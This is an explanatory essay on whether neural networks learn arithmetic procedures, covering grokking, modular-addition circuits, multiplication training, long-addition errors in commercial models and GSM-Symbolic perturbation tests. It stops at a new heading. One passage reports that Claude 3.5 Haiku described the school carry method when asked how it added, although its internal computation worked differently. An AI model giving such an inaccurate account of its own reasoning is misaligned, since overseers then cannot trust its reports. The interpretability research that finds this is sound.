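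Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar restraint. But Power and colleagues produced their million-step curve without weight decay, so it is not the only possible cause. They found that random noise in training also helps networks generalise, although weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traces the delay to the overall size of the weights. Networks can fit the training data with weights of almost any size above some minimum, but they do well on new data only when the weights are within a middle range. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its training data first and generalises later, as its weights shrink. Liu and colleagues used this finding to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate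 it in networks trained on arithmetic. The delay is thus a side effect of the training set-up, and a network can learn a rule without it.

### The same answers from different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many transformers on addition with a modulus of 59 and found that they did not all add the same way. Some used the algorithm described above, called the Clock. Others used one called the Pizza, which starts from the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 8 and 7 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies towards half past seven. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards half past one, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the network only has to find the one nearest the midpoint.

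The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. Their midpoint is then the centre, where all the lines meet, so it can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, even though the answers differ. Networks get around this by using several circles that fail on different pairs. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of sums, three circles for 91%, and the whole network for 100%.

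The design of the network influenced which algorithm it learned. The Clock requires multiplication, which the attention step can perform, while the Pizza needs little more than absolute values, which the conventional part of each layer computes easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened attention, networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza, and some used a mixture. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. The others placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

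Whether these are different algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions in deeper networks all use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that an hour on the clock is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 8 + 7 the remainders are 0 and 3, and the only hour with both is 3. A prime modulus such as 113 or 59 cannot be split in this way. They propose that each group of neurons instead narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on one circle, and that only the right answer is in every group's selection. They found this pattern in networks of one to four layers, and confirmed their prediction that the number of circles grows only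 with the logarithm of the modulus. If they are right, training is more consistent than Zhong and colleagues' results suggest, though it can still produce solutions that differ in details the loss does not determine.

With modular addition, the choice makes no difference to the answers, but it can make a great difference on inputs unlike the training data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, using a tiny artificial language whose only texts are a number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules describe it: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never follows a b. They trained a transformer to predict such texts as well as possible, then gave it openings that break the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether it would still balance the letters, here by adding bb. On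 average it did so in 43.7% of cases. They trained two more models with extra examples, helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three models reached the same lowest possible loss on new texts from the language, but balanced the letters at very different rates.

The loss could not distinguish the three models because it measures predictions only on text that occurs, and abaa never occurs. Reizinger and colleagues say that large language models should be studied in this "saturation regime", where the loss has reached its minimum even on new text and several different models share that minimum. Whatever a model does with abaa must then come from its design and its training method. The same reasoning applies to a model that has seen only sums of up to ten digits, since its loss on those sums does not measure how well it handles eleven-digit sums.

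### Multiplying two four-digit numbers

Multiplication has been used to test reasoning in language models since at least 2023, when Dziri and colleagues used it alongside logic puzzles in *Faith and Fate* to find the limits of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also found limits in models they trained on the tasks, with or without written steps. One explanation they analysed is that small errors accumulate over many steps. Another is that the network never learns the steps properly, which we can check in small networks.

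Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 examples to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. It got less than 1% of the answers entirely right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. More than four times as much training did not help, and a 12-layer network did no better. The two-layer network learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned four of the middle digits.

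The middle digits are the hardest because they depend on the most information. To multiply 12 by 34, you start with the units, 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds are 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, and the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of these small products. A network that ignores just one of them will usually get the digit wrong, so learning the other nine helps little.

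The same two-layer network learned to multiply when Bai and colleagues changed the training. At first, each example showed the working between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, the working was 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, they deleted another eight tokens from the start of the working, until none was left. After 13 passes, the network got all of 1,000 new problems right without writing any steps.

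In the first layer of the network that succeeded, each attention head (one of several attention steps that run in parallel) reads one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. When the network is about to write an answer digit, the second layer's heads read from the positions that hold the products it needs. A probe could read the running total for each column, including the carry, far more accurately from this network than from the one that had failed. Changing a digit in the question also changed the answer digits that depend on it, while some of these effects were missing in the failed network.

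If the first network failed because it hadn't learned to keep a running total, then teaching this directly should help. Bai and colleagues trained a new network on bare questions and answers, with an extra penalty for failing to predict the running total at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. Both remedies work, but in each case people who already knew long multiplication supplied part of the procedure, so they are weaker evidence than modular addition that a network finds procedures on its own.

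A later experiment needed much less help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million products of the same size, again without written steps. With the digits packed together, the network reached 1% accuracy. With a space between adjacent digits, three networks reached 89%, 80% and 78%. They suggest that spaces help because the network predicts each digit from the position of the token before it. If that token is a digit, the network has to represent it and work out the next digit at the same position, while a space leaves the position free for the calculation. They ran the packed format only once, but the gap is very large and agrees with Bai and colleagues' result for ordinary training.

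In the networks that learned, the activity at each space represented the carry as an angle on a ring, much as the modular addition network represents numbers. Satariyan and colleagues copied this activity from one problem into another that had a different carry. For the fourth digit from the right, the answer changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases in one test, and in 95 to 100% in another across several sizes of change. The swap worked only partly for some other digits, and the copied activity may represent the column's total rather than just the carry. Even so, the experiment comes close to the carry-switching test for long addition. The networks' remaining mistakes also fit a slightly imprecise carrying procedure, since wrong digits were almost always off by one.

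Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and denies that multiplication is hard for neural networks. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves neighbouring digits, and distant connections appear only when someone writes the problem as a single line of text. Wei laid out the products of the digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 adjustable numbers to update each cell from its neighbours. It learned from binary numbers of two to six digits and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without an error in any test. Because Wei had prepared the grid and given the correct result of every step during training, the network had to learn only one small rule, which it learned exactly and could repeat on larger numbers. A transformer trained in the same way also predicted single steps perfectly,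 but its answers collapsed when it had to repeat them on numbers larger than those in training, so it had not learned the same rule.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

Bai and colleagues' failed network was the same size as their successful one, so some setting of its weights multiplies correctly, but ordinary training did not find it. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights only in small steps, so it can get stuck where no small change helps much, even though a completely different setting would be far better. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument pointed to this gap between the best possible predictor and the one that training produces.

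*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that a sufficiently large next-token predictor can represent any pattern of text, including correct plans and proofs, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. LeCun's objection about accumulating errors still applies, since a model with a 1% chance of error on each token has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model has still learned nearly the right predictions, and that a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct its errors. They were interested in a worse possibility, that training might fail to produce accurate predictions at all.

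Their example is a puzzle about paths. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and the model reads a shuffled list of their links together with a goal at the end of one path. Suppose one path runs from S through A and B to C, and another from S through D and E to F. If the goal is F, the answer is the path S, D, E, F. Only D is hard to find, because the model has to trace the path back from F. It can then look up the link that starts at D and the one that starts at E.

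The difficulty comes from teacher forcing, the practice of training a model to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output. When the model has to predict E, it already has D, so it quickly learns to look up the next link. From then on, it learns nothing about tracing paths backwards from most of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements. Transformers and Mamba, a model with a different design, all ended up choosing the first step at random. They were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five, although the test puzzles were of the same kind as the 200,000 in training. Some of the models trained for as many as 500 passes, to see whether they would grok.

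Given a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed the wrong path to its end. Even small models learned the task when trained to write the path backwards from the goal, which requires only looking up links. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training, which removes the shortcut, also helped in some of the easier cases.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but disputed part of the explanation. Models still failed when they had to give only the first step, so having to predict the easy steps as well cannot be the cause. The puzzle's layout mattered a great deal. When Frydenlund kept each path's links together in order and put the question before the list, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of paths from two to five, with ordinary teacher forcing. Changing the training target can also help.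 *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that, on the hardest version tested, the only model with perfect accuracy had also learned to predict the order in which later tokens would appear.

Spaces between digits, the order of a list and an additional training target all affect how well a network learns, though none of them changes the procedure it has to learn. This is good evidence that these failures come from training, not from the networks being unable to represent the solution. It also means that success or failure with one format is a poor guide to what networks in general can learn.

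### Are these networks too small to tell us anything?

A reader might object that a tiny network trained on a complete table has little in common with a commercial language model. The modular addition network had a single task, error-free data and thousands of passes over the same few thousand sums. A large model trains on trillions of tokens across many subjects and processes most passages only once or a few times.

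The objection is strong against treating grokking as a general account of how large models learn. Even small networks do not show the delay reliably. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of network sizes that grok reliably narrows as the modulus grows. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed the delay in all ten runs. In large models, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no single moment at which a model moves from memorising to generalising. A model memorises different groups of training texts at different times, and its performance on related test problems, including mathematical ones, often jumps after its loss on those texts has levelled off. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), which reports a similar delay in learning grammar, warns that some of the evidence from large models comes from tests after further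 fine-tuning, so the jumps may not be due to pretraining alone.

The objection is weaker against the narrower conclusions. The five circles in the addition network are evidence against the claim that fitting examples can never produce a procedure, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim, even in a small network. The failed multiplication network also refutes the claim that training on correct answers always leads to the procedure. These results don't show how often each outcome occurs in a model trained on human text.

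Large models can also use worked steps, which the multiplication experiments deliberately left out. Satariyan and colleagues report that their small network reached 100% after 13,000 training steps when it could write out its working. They otherwise withheld the working so that they could study the calculation inside the network. Much of the text that large models learn from contains worked steps, and reasoning models write their own, so large models may be able to multiply even if they can't do it in a single pass. Size may also help. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model with 2 billion adjustable numbers reached 95% on multiplication after specific training, compared with 1% for their own small networks, though 95% is still not a reliable procedure.

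Nobody has yet found anything in a model of commercial size as clear as the five circles. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) writes that he knows of no earlier work establishing a conventional algorithm inside a large reasoning model. In his tests on one such model with 7 billion parameters, probes could read the carries in addition, but editing the carries did not reliably change the answer.

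## Adding long numbers without a calculator

A language model's mistakes can help show how it works, even when nobody can trace the calculation inside it. Long addition is useful for studying these mistakes because the right answers are easy to compute and the model cannot have memorised them.

Bie and colleagues, who work at Google, tested six models, one of them both with and without the ability to run code. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers, making 10,000 sums in all. They asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." with the numbers filled in. They marked leniently, ignoring commas and, if a reply contained several numbers, taking the one closest to the correct sum. For example, "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as right when the sum was 1234.

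Without code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. A model sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones. Other prompts made no clear difference.

### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Most of the models' mistakes look like a failure at one of two steps in long addition, lining up the digits or carrying.

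The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If you write the second number one place too far to the right, you are adding 123,456 to 5,555,550, which gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as a misalignment error if its first six digits matched those of the sum you get after shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. A random wrong answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 times.

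A close-carry error is a carrying mistake that happens where a column adds up to 9 or 10, just below or at the threshold for a carry. In 47 + 32 the units add up to 9, so the answer is 79, but a model that carries anyway writes an answer in the eighties. In 47 + 33 the units add up to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes an answer in the seventies instead of 80. Bie and colleagues counted a mistake as a close-carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was one too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or one too low and that column added up to 10.

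These two kinds of error account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's mistakes were close-carry errors, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. A close-carry error usually leaves the rest of the answer correct, but a misalignment can make nearly every digit wrong. Some models also produced answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, sometimes thousands of digits long.

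Misalignment seems to depend on how the software splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the numbers' length was divisible by three. A nine-digit number splits evenly into three-digit tokens, but a ten-digit number leaves one digit over, which changes the place value of every other token. In 123456789 the token 456 counts thousands, but in 1234567890 it counts tens of thousands. GPT-5 may sometimes fail to account for the leftover digit and put digits in the wrong place.

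The sizes of the shifts are also consistent with this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to read three digits at a time, most often shifted a number by exactly three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read single digits, usually shifted it by one. Both shifts equal one token. The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, though, so longer tokens are not necessarily worse. The errors may come from mixing tokens of different lengths.

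### A small risk at every close carry

Bie and colleagues propose a very simple description of the carrying mistakes. At each close carry the model errs with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, and it gets everything else right. If a sum contains n close carries, the probability of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This is the formula behind LeCun's objection that errors build up token by token. About one column in five of a random sum is a close carry, the hardest kind of column. If the model gets 2% of close carries wrong (p = 0.02), it gets about 90% of 25-digit sums right, since they have about five close carries. It gets about 74% (0.98¹⁵) of 75-digit sums right, with about 15 close carries, and about 67% of 100-digit sums, with about 20.

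The description also predicts where the first mistake will fall. The chance of getting i close carries right and then failing on the next is p(1 − p)ⁱ, which for p = 0.02 falls slowly from 2% at the first close carry to 1.5% at the fifteenth. Bie and colleagues took the sums with exactly 15 close carries, fitted p to each model's error rate, and compared the predicted positions of first mistakes with the real ones. The predictions were close for Gemma 3 27B and fair for most of the other models. Several models did better than predicted at the last close carry, towards the right-hand end of the sum.

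These look like the slips of someone who knows long addition, since accuracy declines gradually with length and one mistake does not seem to make another more likely. Small models fail much more abruptly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that no finite record of a person's sums can show whether they are adding or following another rule that has matched addition so far. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on numbers of up to six digits. With a format built around the columns of the sum, it got 99.5% of sums right at those lengths, 58% with one or two more digits, and 1.4% with three or four more. The format helped the model use the structure of the numbers, but the model did not learn a rule that worked at any length.

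The large models made carrying mistakes far more often in columns adding up to 9 or 10 than in any others. This does not quite match a careless pupil's mistakes either. For someone who follows the carrying rule, 10 is no harder than 15, because both are more than 9.

This pattern suggests that the models estimate. They write the answer from left to right, so they need the first digit before they have written anything about the other columns. In 4,731 + 2,846, a rough estimate is enough to see that 731 and 846 add up to well over 1,000, so the first digit is 7. But 4,731 + 2,268 is 6,999 and 4,731 + 2,269 is 7,000, which are too close to distinguish with a rough estimate. A slightly noisy estimate would give the right first digit in sums like the first one and sometimes the wrong digit in sums like the other two.

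Studies of models' internal activity also support this. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) mapped a language model's internal states as it added several numbers at once. The states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write next, and each cluster split into strands according to the incoming carry. Mistakes were concentrated between clusters. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises an earlier account by Wen and others, in which errors in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits.

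Bie and colleagues conclude that today's models have not found a reliable way to add. That is true of the models they tested, but those models may still have a procedure that works some of the time. A model that guessed each carry at random would almost never get a 75-digit sum right. The errors are consistent with a model that correctly tries to calculate whether the columns to the right produce a carry, but does so imprecisely.

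### How large models add small numbers

Most research on how large models add internally uses numbers small enough to be single tokens, so it doesn't cover carrying from one token to the next. Even for these small numbers, researchers disagree about whether the models have an algorithm.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this. Most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds whenever the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Suppose a second neuron does the same for numbers ending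 in 8, and a third for numbers between 155 and 165. Only 158 is raised by all three, so it gets the highest score even though no single neuron does the subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, or shortcuts that work for many inputs but not all. They sorted 91% of the important neurons into recognisable types, such as neurons for a range of answers or for even numbers, and switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on the problems that the type should help with, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies during training, the heuristics developed gradually and already explained most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do any. The researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method.

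Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from nearly the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Each model represents a number as a point on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and the others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers.

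The circles work like the dials in the modular addition network. On the circle of ten, 36 is at six tenths of a turn, and on the circle of a hundred it is at 36 hundredths. Adding 59 moves the position on the first circle by nine tenths of a turn and on the second by 59 hundredths. The results are five tenths and 95 hundredths, the positions of 95.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and replaced its state for the first number with the state that the helix formula predicts for a different number. This raised the score of the new sum's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied the whole state from a run on the new sum. A formula with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by 3.1. In GPT-J, they found that the middle layers build a helix for the sum, which later layers turn into an answer. They suspect that the model combines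 the two numbers' helices using the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate that calculation.

The disagreement is mainly about that missing step, because much of the rest of the two accounts is compatible. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be taking its input from the circle of ten, and one that responds to a range of answers could be taking its input from the steady coordinate. The network has an algorithm if it combines the two positions by a rule, and a bag of heuristics if many neurons each cover a part of the table. Either would work for only 10,000 sums, so test results alone cannot show which one the network uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the dials may be only one of several methods that the models use at once, and the helix for the sum has less influence on the answers in Llama than in the other two models.

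Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. The other gets the last digit exactly, because the model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. No step carries a 1, but when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and learned separately to do them through training that rewarded correct predictions.

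The model also used its memorised table of last digits in text that does not look like a sum. In a list of scientific references, it had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1995, and the same "6 plus 9" component was active. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses one mechanism for hours, days and months. Asked for the month five months after October, the model first adds 10 and 5 in ordinary base ten and then converts 15 into 3, for March. In this mechanism, 28 neurons do most of the addition. A model that stored separate answers for clocks and calendars would not behave like this. The models can apply what they have learned to quantities that they have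 to work out from context.

The circles themselves are weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic patterns in the number representations of every language model it compared, but a simple classifier could separate the numbers only under some combinations of training data, network design, tokens and training method. A model can therefore have the circles without having them in a form useful for arithmetic.

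### Carries that a probe can read but nobody can switch

An algorithm for long addition needs a carry, and Dalton points out that nobody had found a state in a large model that both changes one digit of an answer correctly and updates the carry. He looked for one in the open model Olmo-3 because its developers have published a copy from the end of each stage of post-training: training on example answers, then training on preferences, and finally reinforcement learning on checked answers.

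He used sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers and first checked whether the model could have memorised them. He searched 2.6 million published post-training records and found 76 of his 98 different two-digit sums, one four-digit sum (9999 + 1) and no six-digit sums. The three copies still got 60% to 73% of the six-digit sums right. He did not search the pretraining text, but there are too many six-digit sums for memorisation to explain those scores.

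At the end of the question, probes correctly predicted whether a column had a carry in 71 to 74% of cases, compared with 55 to 57% for always guessing the more common answer. A clean record of the carries would allow much higher accuracy. Rough information about how large the digits are would also predict a carry better than chance.

Dalton then tried to switch the carries. He chose pairs of problems in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Pushing the model's state in the direction that the probe associated with a carry had no more effect than pushing it in random directions. A more elaborate method learned from 1,024 pairs which part of the state to swap between two problems. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the first copy of the model and 12.5% for the final one. Copying the activity at eight neighbouring tokens from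 one problem into the other did not produce the predicted answer in any of 64 pairs. A similar test on Satariyan and colleagues' small multiplication network succeeded far more often.

These failures are hard to interpret. The model may have no carry that works like the one in the school method, or it may spread the carry over too many tokens and layers for Dalton's edits to reach. The pattern of its mistakes is some evidence against the school method. A model that worked from right to left should easily write the answer starting with the units, but the final copy's accuracy was 57% in that order and 86% in the usual order, though on different sums. Sums in which a carry runs through every column were among the easiest, with at least 97% right. The hardest, with 66 to 74% right, had digits that suggest carries but form no long chain, and these would not be harder for someone working through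 the columns.

The clearest effect of reinforcement learning was on the model's written reasoning. Dalton had all three copies write out their working for the same 77 sums, then had every copy finish each text. The final copy's working led to more right answers than the others', whichever copy finished it. When he hid both the step that worked out a carry and the step that used it, the final copy got later digits wrong more often than when he hid two random steps. So the written carries affect the answer, whether or not the internal ones do.

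Written working can also make answers less accurate. On another 100 sums, mostly two-digit, the first copy got 99 right with no working, 89 with its own working and 96 with the final copy's working. On ten of these sums, the first copy's working ended in a wrong answer that neither copy would have given without it. Given that working, the first copy repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final copy seven times.

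### Written working and code

One could object that the prompt "Write just the answer" tests mental arithmetic, and that few people who know how to add could add two 75-digit numbers in their heads. The prompt discourages written steps, although a reasoning model can still work privately before it answers. Bie and colleagues reply that an intelligent system should not depend much on how the user words a request, as long as the meaning is clear.

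Networks can add long numbers without written steps, which weakens the objection. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote the weights for addition directly into two small language models, adding new neurons and attention heads. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. In all ten attempts, the resulting model got every sum right in a test with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 30 digits, replying with only the final number. When the researchers instead trained one of the models conventionally on the same practice material, its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. As in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments, ordinary training did not find a solution that the network could represent.

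Running code solves the practical problem of getting the right sum. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code in Bie and colleagues' test, it usually wrote a short Python program, and its accuracy stayed close to 100%. Its few mistakes came from not using the program or from copying the output wrongly. This is evidence that the model has learned to recognise an addition problem and translate it into a program, but Python does the adding.

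By the autumn of 2026, newer models could do very long sums by reasoning in text. On 31 October, Mohsenvand (2026, *Sketchpad*) gave ten language models 20 sums at each of five lengths. He asked for the exact integer and allowed up to 32,768 tokens of output, including reasoning. For five of these models, the table shows how many of the 20 sums they got right at each length.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
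|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Many failures on the longest sums happened because the model ran out of tokens. A limit of 32,768 tokens leaves about 33 for each column of a 1,000-digit sum, and DeepSeek ran out in 17 of its 18 failures at that length. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their wrong answers were complete and looked just like correct ones, but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. If a single slip caused each of Claude's three wrong answers at 1,000 digits, it made three slips in 20,000 columns.

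This is a large improvement on February's results, when most models were already making mistakes at 20 digits. But the October prompt did not ask for just the answer, and Mohsenvand set the reasoning effort to high, so the improvement could come from better models, better conditions, or both. As Kambhampati's view would lead us to expect, the newer models pushed the limit back without removing it. In Bubeck's favour, the three leading models made no mistakes at 100 digits, the longest numbers in Bie and colleagues' test. But each length had only 20 sums, so a model with an error rate of several per cent could still get a perfect score.

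More testing would narrow that range but could not prove that a model always adds correctly. Mohsenvand's computer-checked Lean proof shows that no finite test can guarantee correctness at every length when each step can read the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, he can construct a system that passes them all and then fails on a longer problem. The theorem formalizes Kripke's worry about finite records, but it does not imply that any actual model will fail.

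He then built a system that avoids the problem by limiting what the network sees. A program shows a small model one column at a time, made up of two digits and a possible carry, and the model returns the column's total. Either digit can also be blank, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible columns, and he could check them all. Once the model got all of them right, the system could add numbers of any length without error, provided the program was correct. The network had learned the addition table with carries, and the program handled the movement from one column to the next.

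## School problems reworded and puzzles made longer

In a school word problem, unlike a long sum, a model has to work out which calculations to do, and it may get the answer right only because it has seen the same story before. Researchers check for this with perturbation tests, in which they change features of a problem that should not affect whether anyone can solve it and see whether accuracy drops. Researchers at Apple published the best-known such test in 2024 and followed it in 2025 with a study of puzzles that need more and more moves. Sceptics often cite both studies as evidence that models only imitate reasoning, but critics have found faults in both.

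### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its questions and answers are public, so copies may have got into training text. To find out how much the scores depend on the exact questions, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the test questions into templates. A template for one of them, about the price of a phone call, looks roughly like this:

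```
A call from a {place} costs ${a} a minute.
After {n} minutes, the price drops to ${b} a minute.
How much does a {t}-minute call cost?
```

Conditions: n is less than t, and b is less than a
Answer: n × a + (t − n) × b
```

If a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A program can fill in other values and calculate the new answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each question and gave them to 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

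They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra conditions. In the phone question, the first condition drops the price again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. The second adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18. In a last set, each question contained a sentence that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models.

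| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Changing only the names and numbers in the problems had a small effect on the best models and a larger one on some others. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, and Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%. Changing the names alone had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training. They conclude that the models try to reproduce steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

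Chance could explain some of these differences. A model that would get 87% of all such questions right will often score three points higher or lower on a particular set of 100. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. When Desi Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores, several of the differences were no longer significant. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right under any names, so the variation is itself evidence against understanding. This is a fair point about Gemma 2 9B, which got some questions right in their original form and wrong when only the names were different, although by the same standard any careless slip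 would count against a pupil's understanding.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for each question's difficulty. They found a significant drop in only eight. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so some of the drops are probably real. The templates also contained larger numbers than the original questions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the larger numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

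Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt. Some versions reworded the solutions, and others replaced them with short Python programs, so that the model wrote a program and the computer did the arithmetic. With programs, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. In five of the eight models, the drop disappeared under every alternative prompt. For only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

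Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its written calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a question takes four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about two points, but the score fell by almost eight. Arithmetic explains even less of the drop on questions with extra conditions. Gemma 2 9B got 97.1% of its calculations right on these questions, but only 41.8% of its answers were right when there were two more conditions.

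Longer problems are harder for people too, so lower scores on them do not prove that a model lacks a method. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it significant that accuracy fell faster with each extra condition, although they admit that one condition does not always add exactly one step. They also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. It did slightly better on such questions and worse on those with two. Had it learned the method from the shorter questions, it would not have got worse at the longer ones. However, o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, did about as well on the hardest versions as on the easiest.

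Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from the original study, so their results weaken the 2024 conclusion but don't show how newer models would do. GSM1k, another test for memorised questions, gives some indication. Its 1,000 new problems match GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of people who solve them. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, and the gap tended to be larger for models that gave the text of GSM8K questions a higher probability. The most advanced families of models had little or no gap.

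### Five small kiwis

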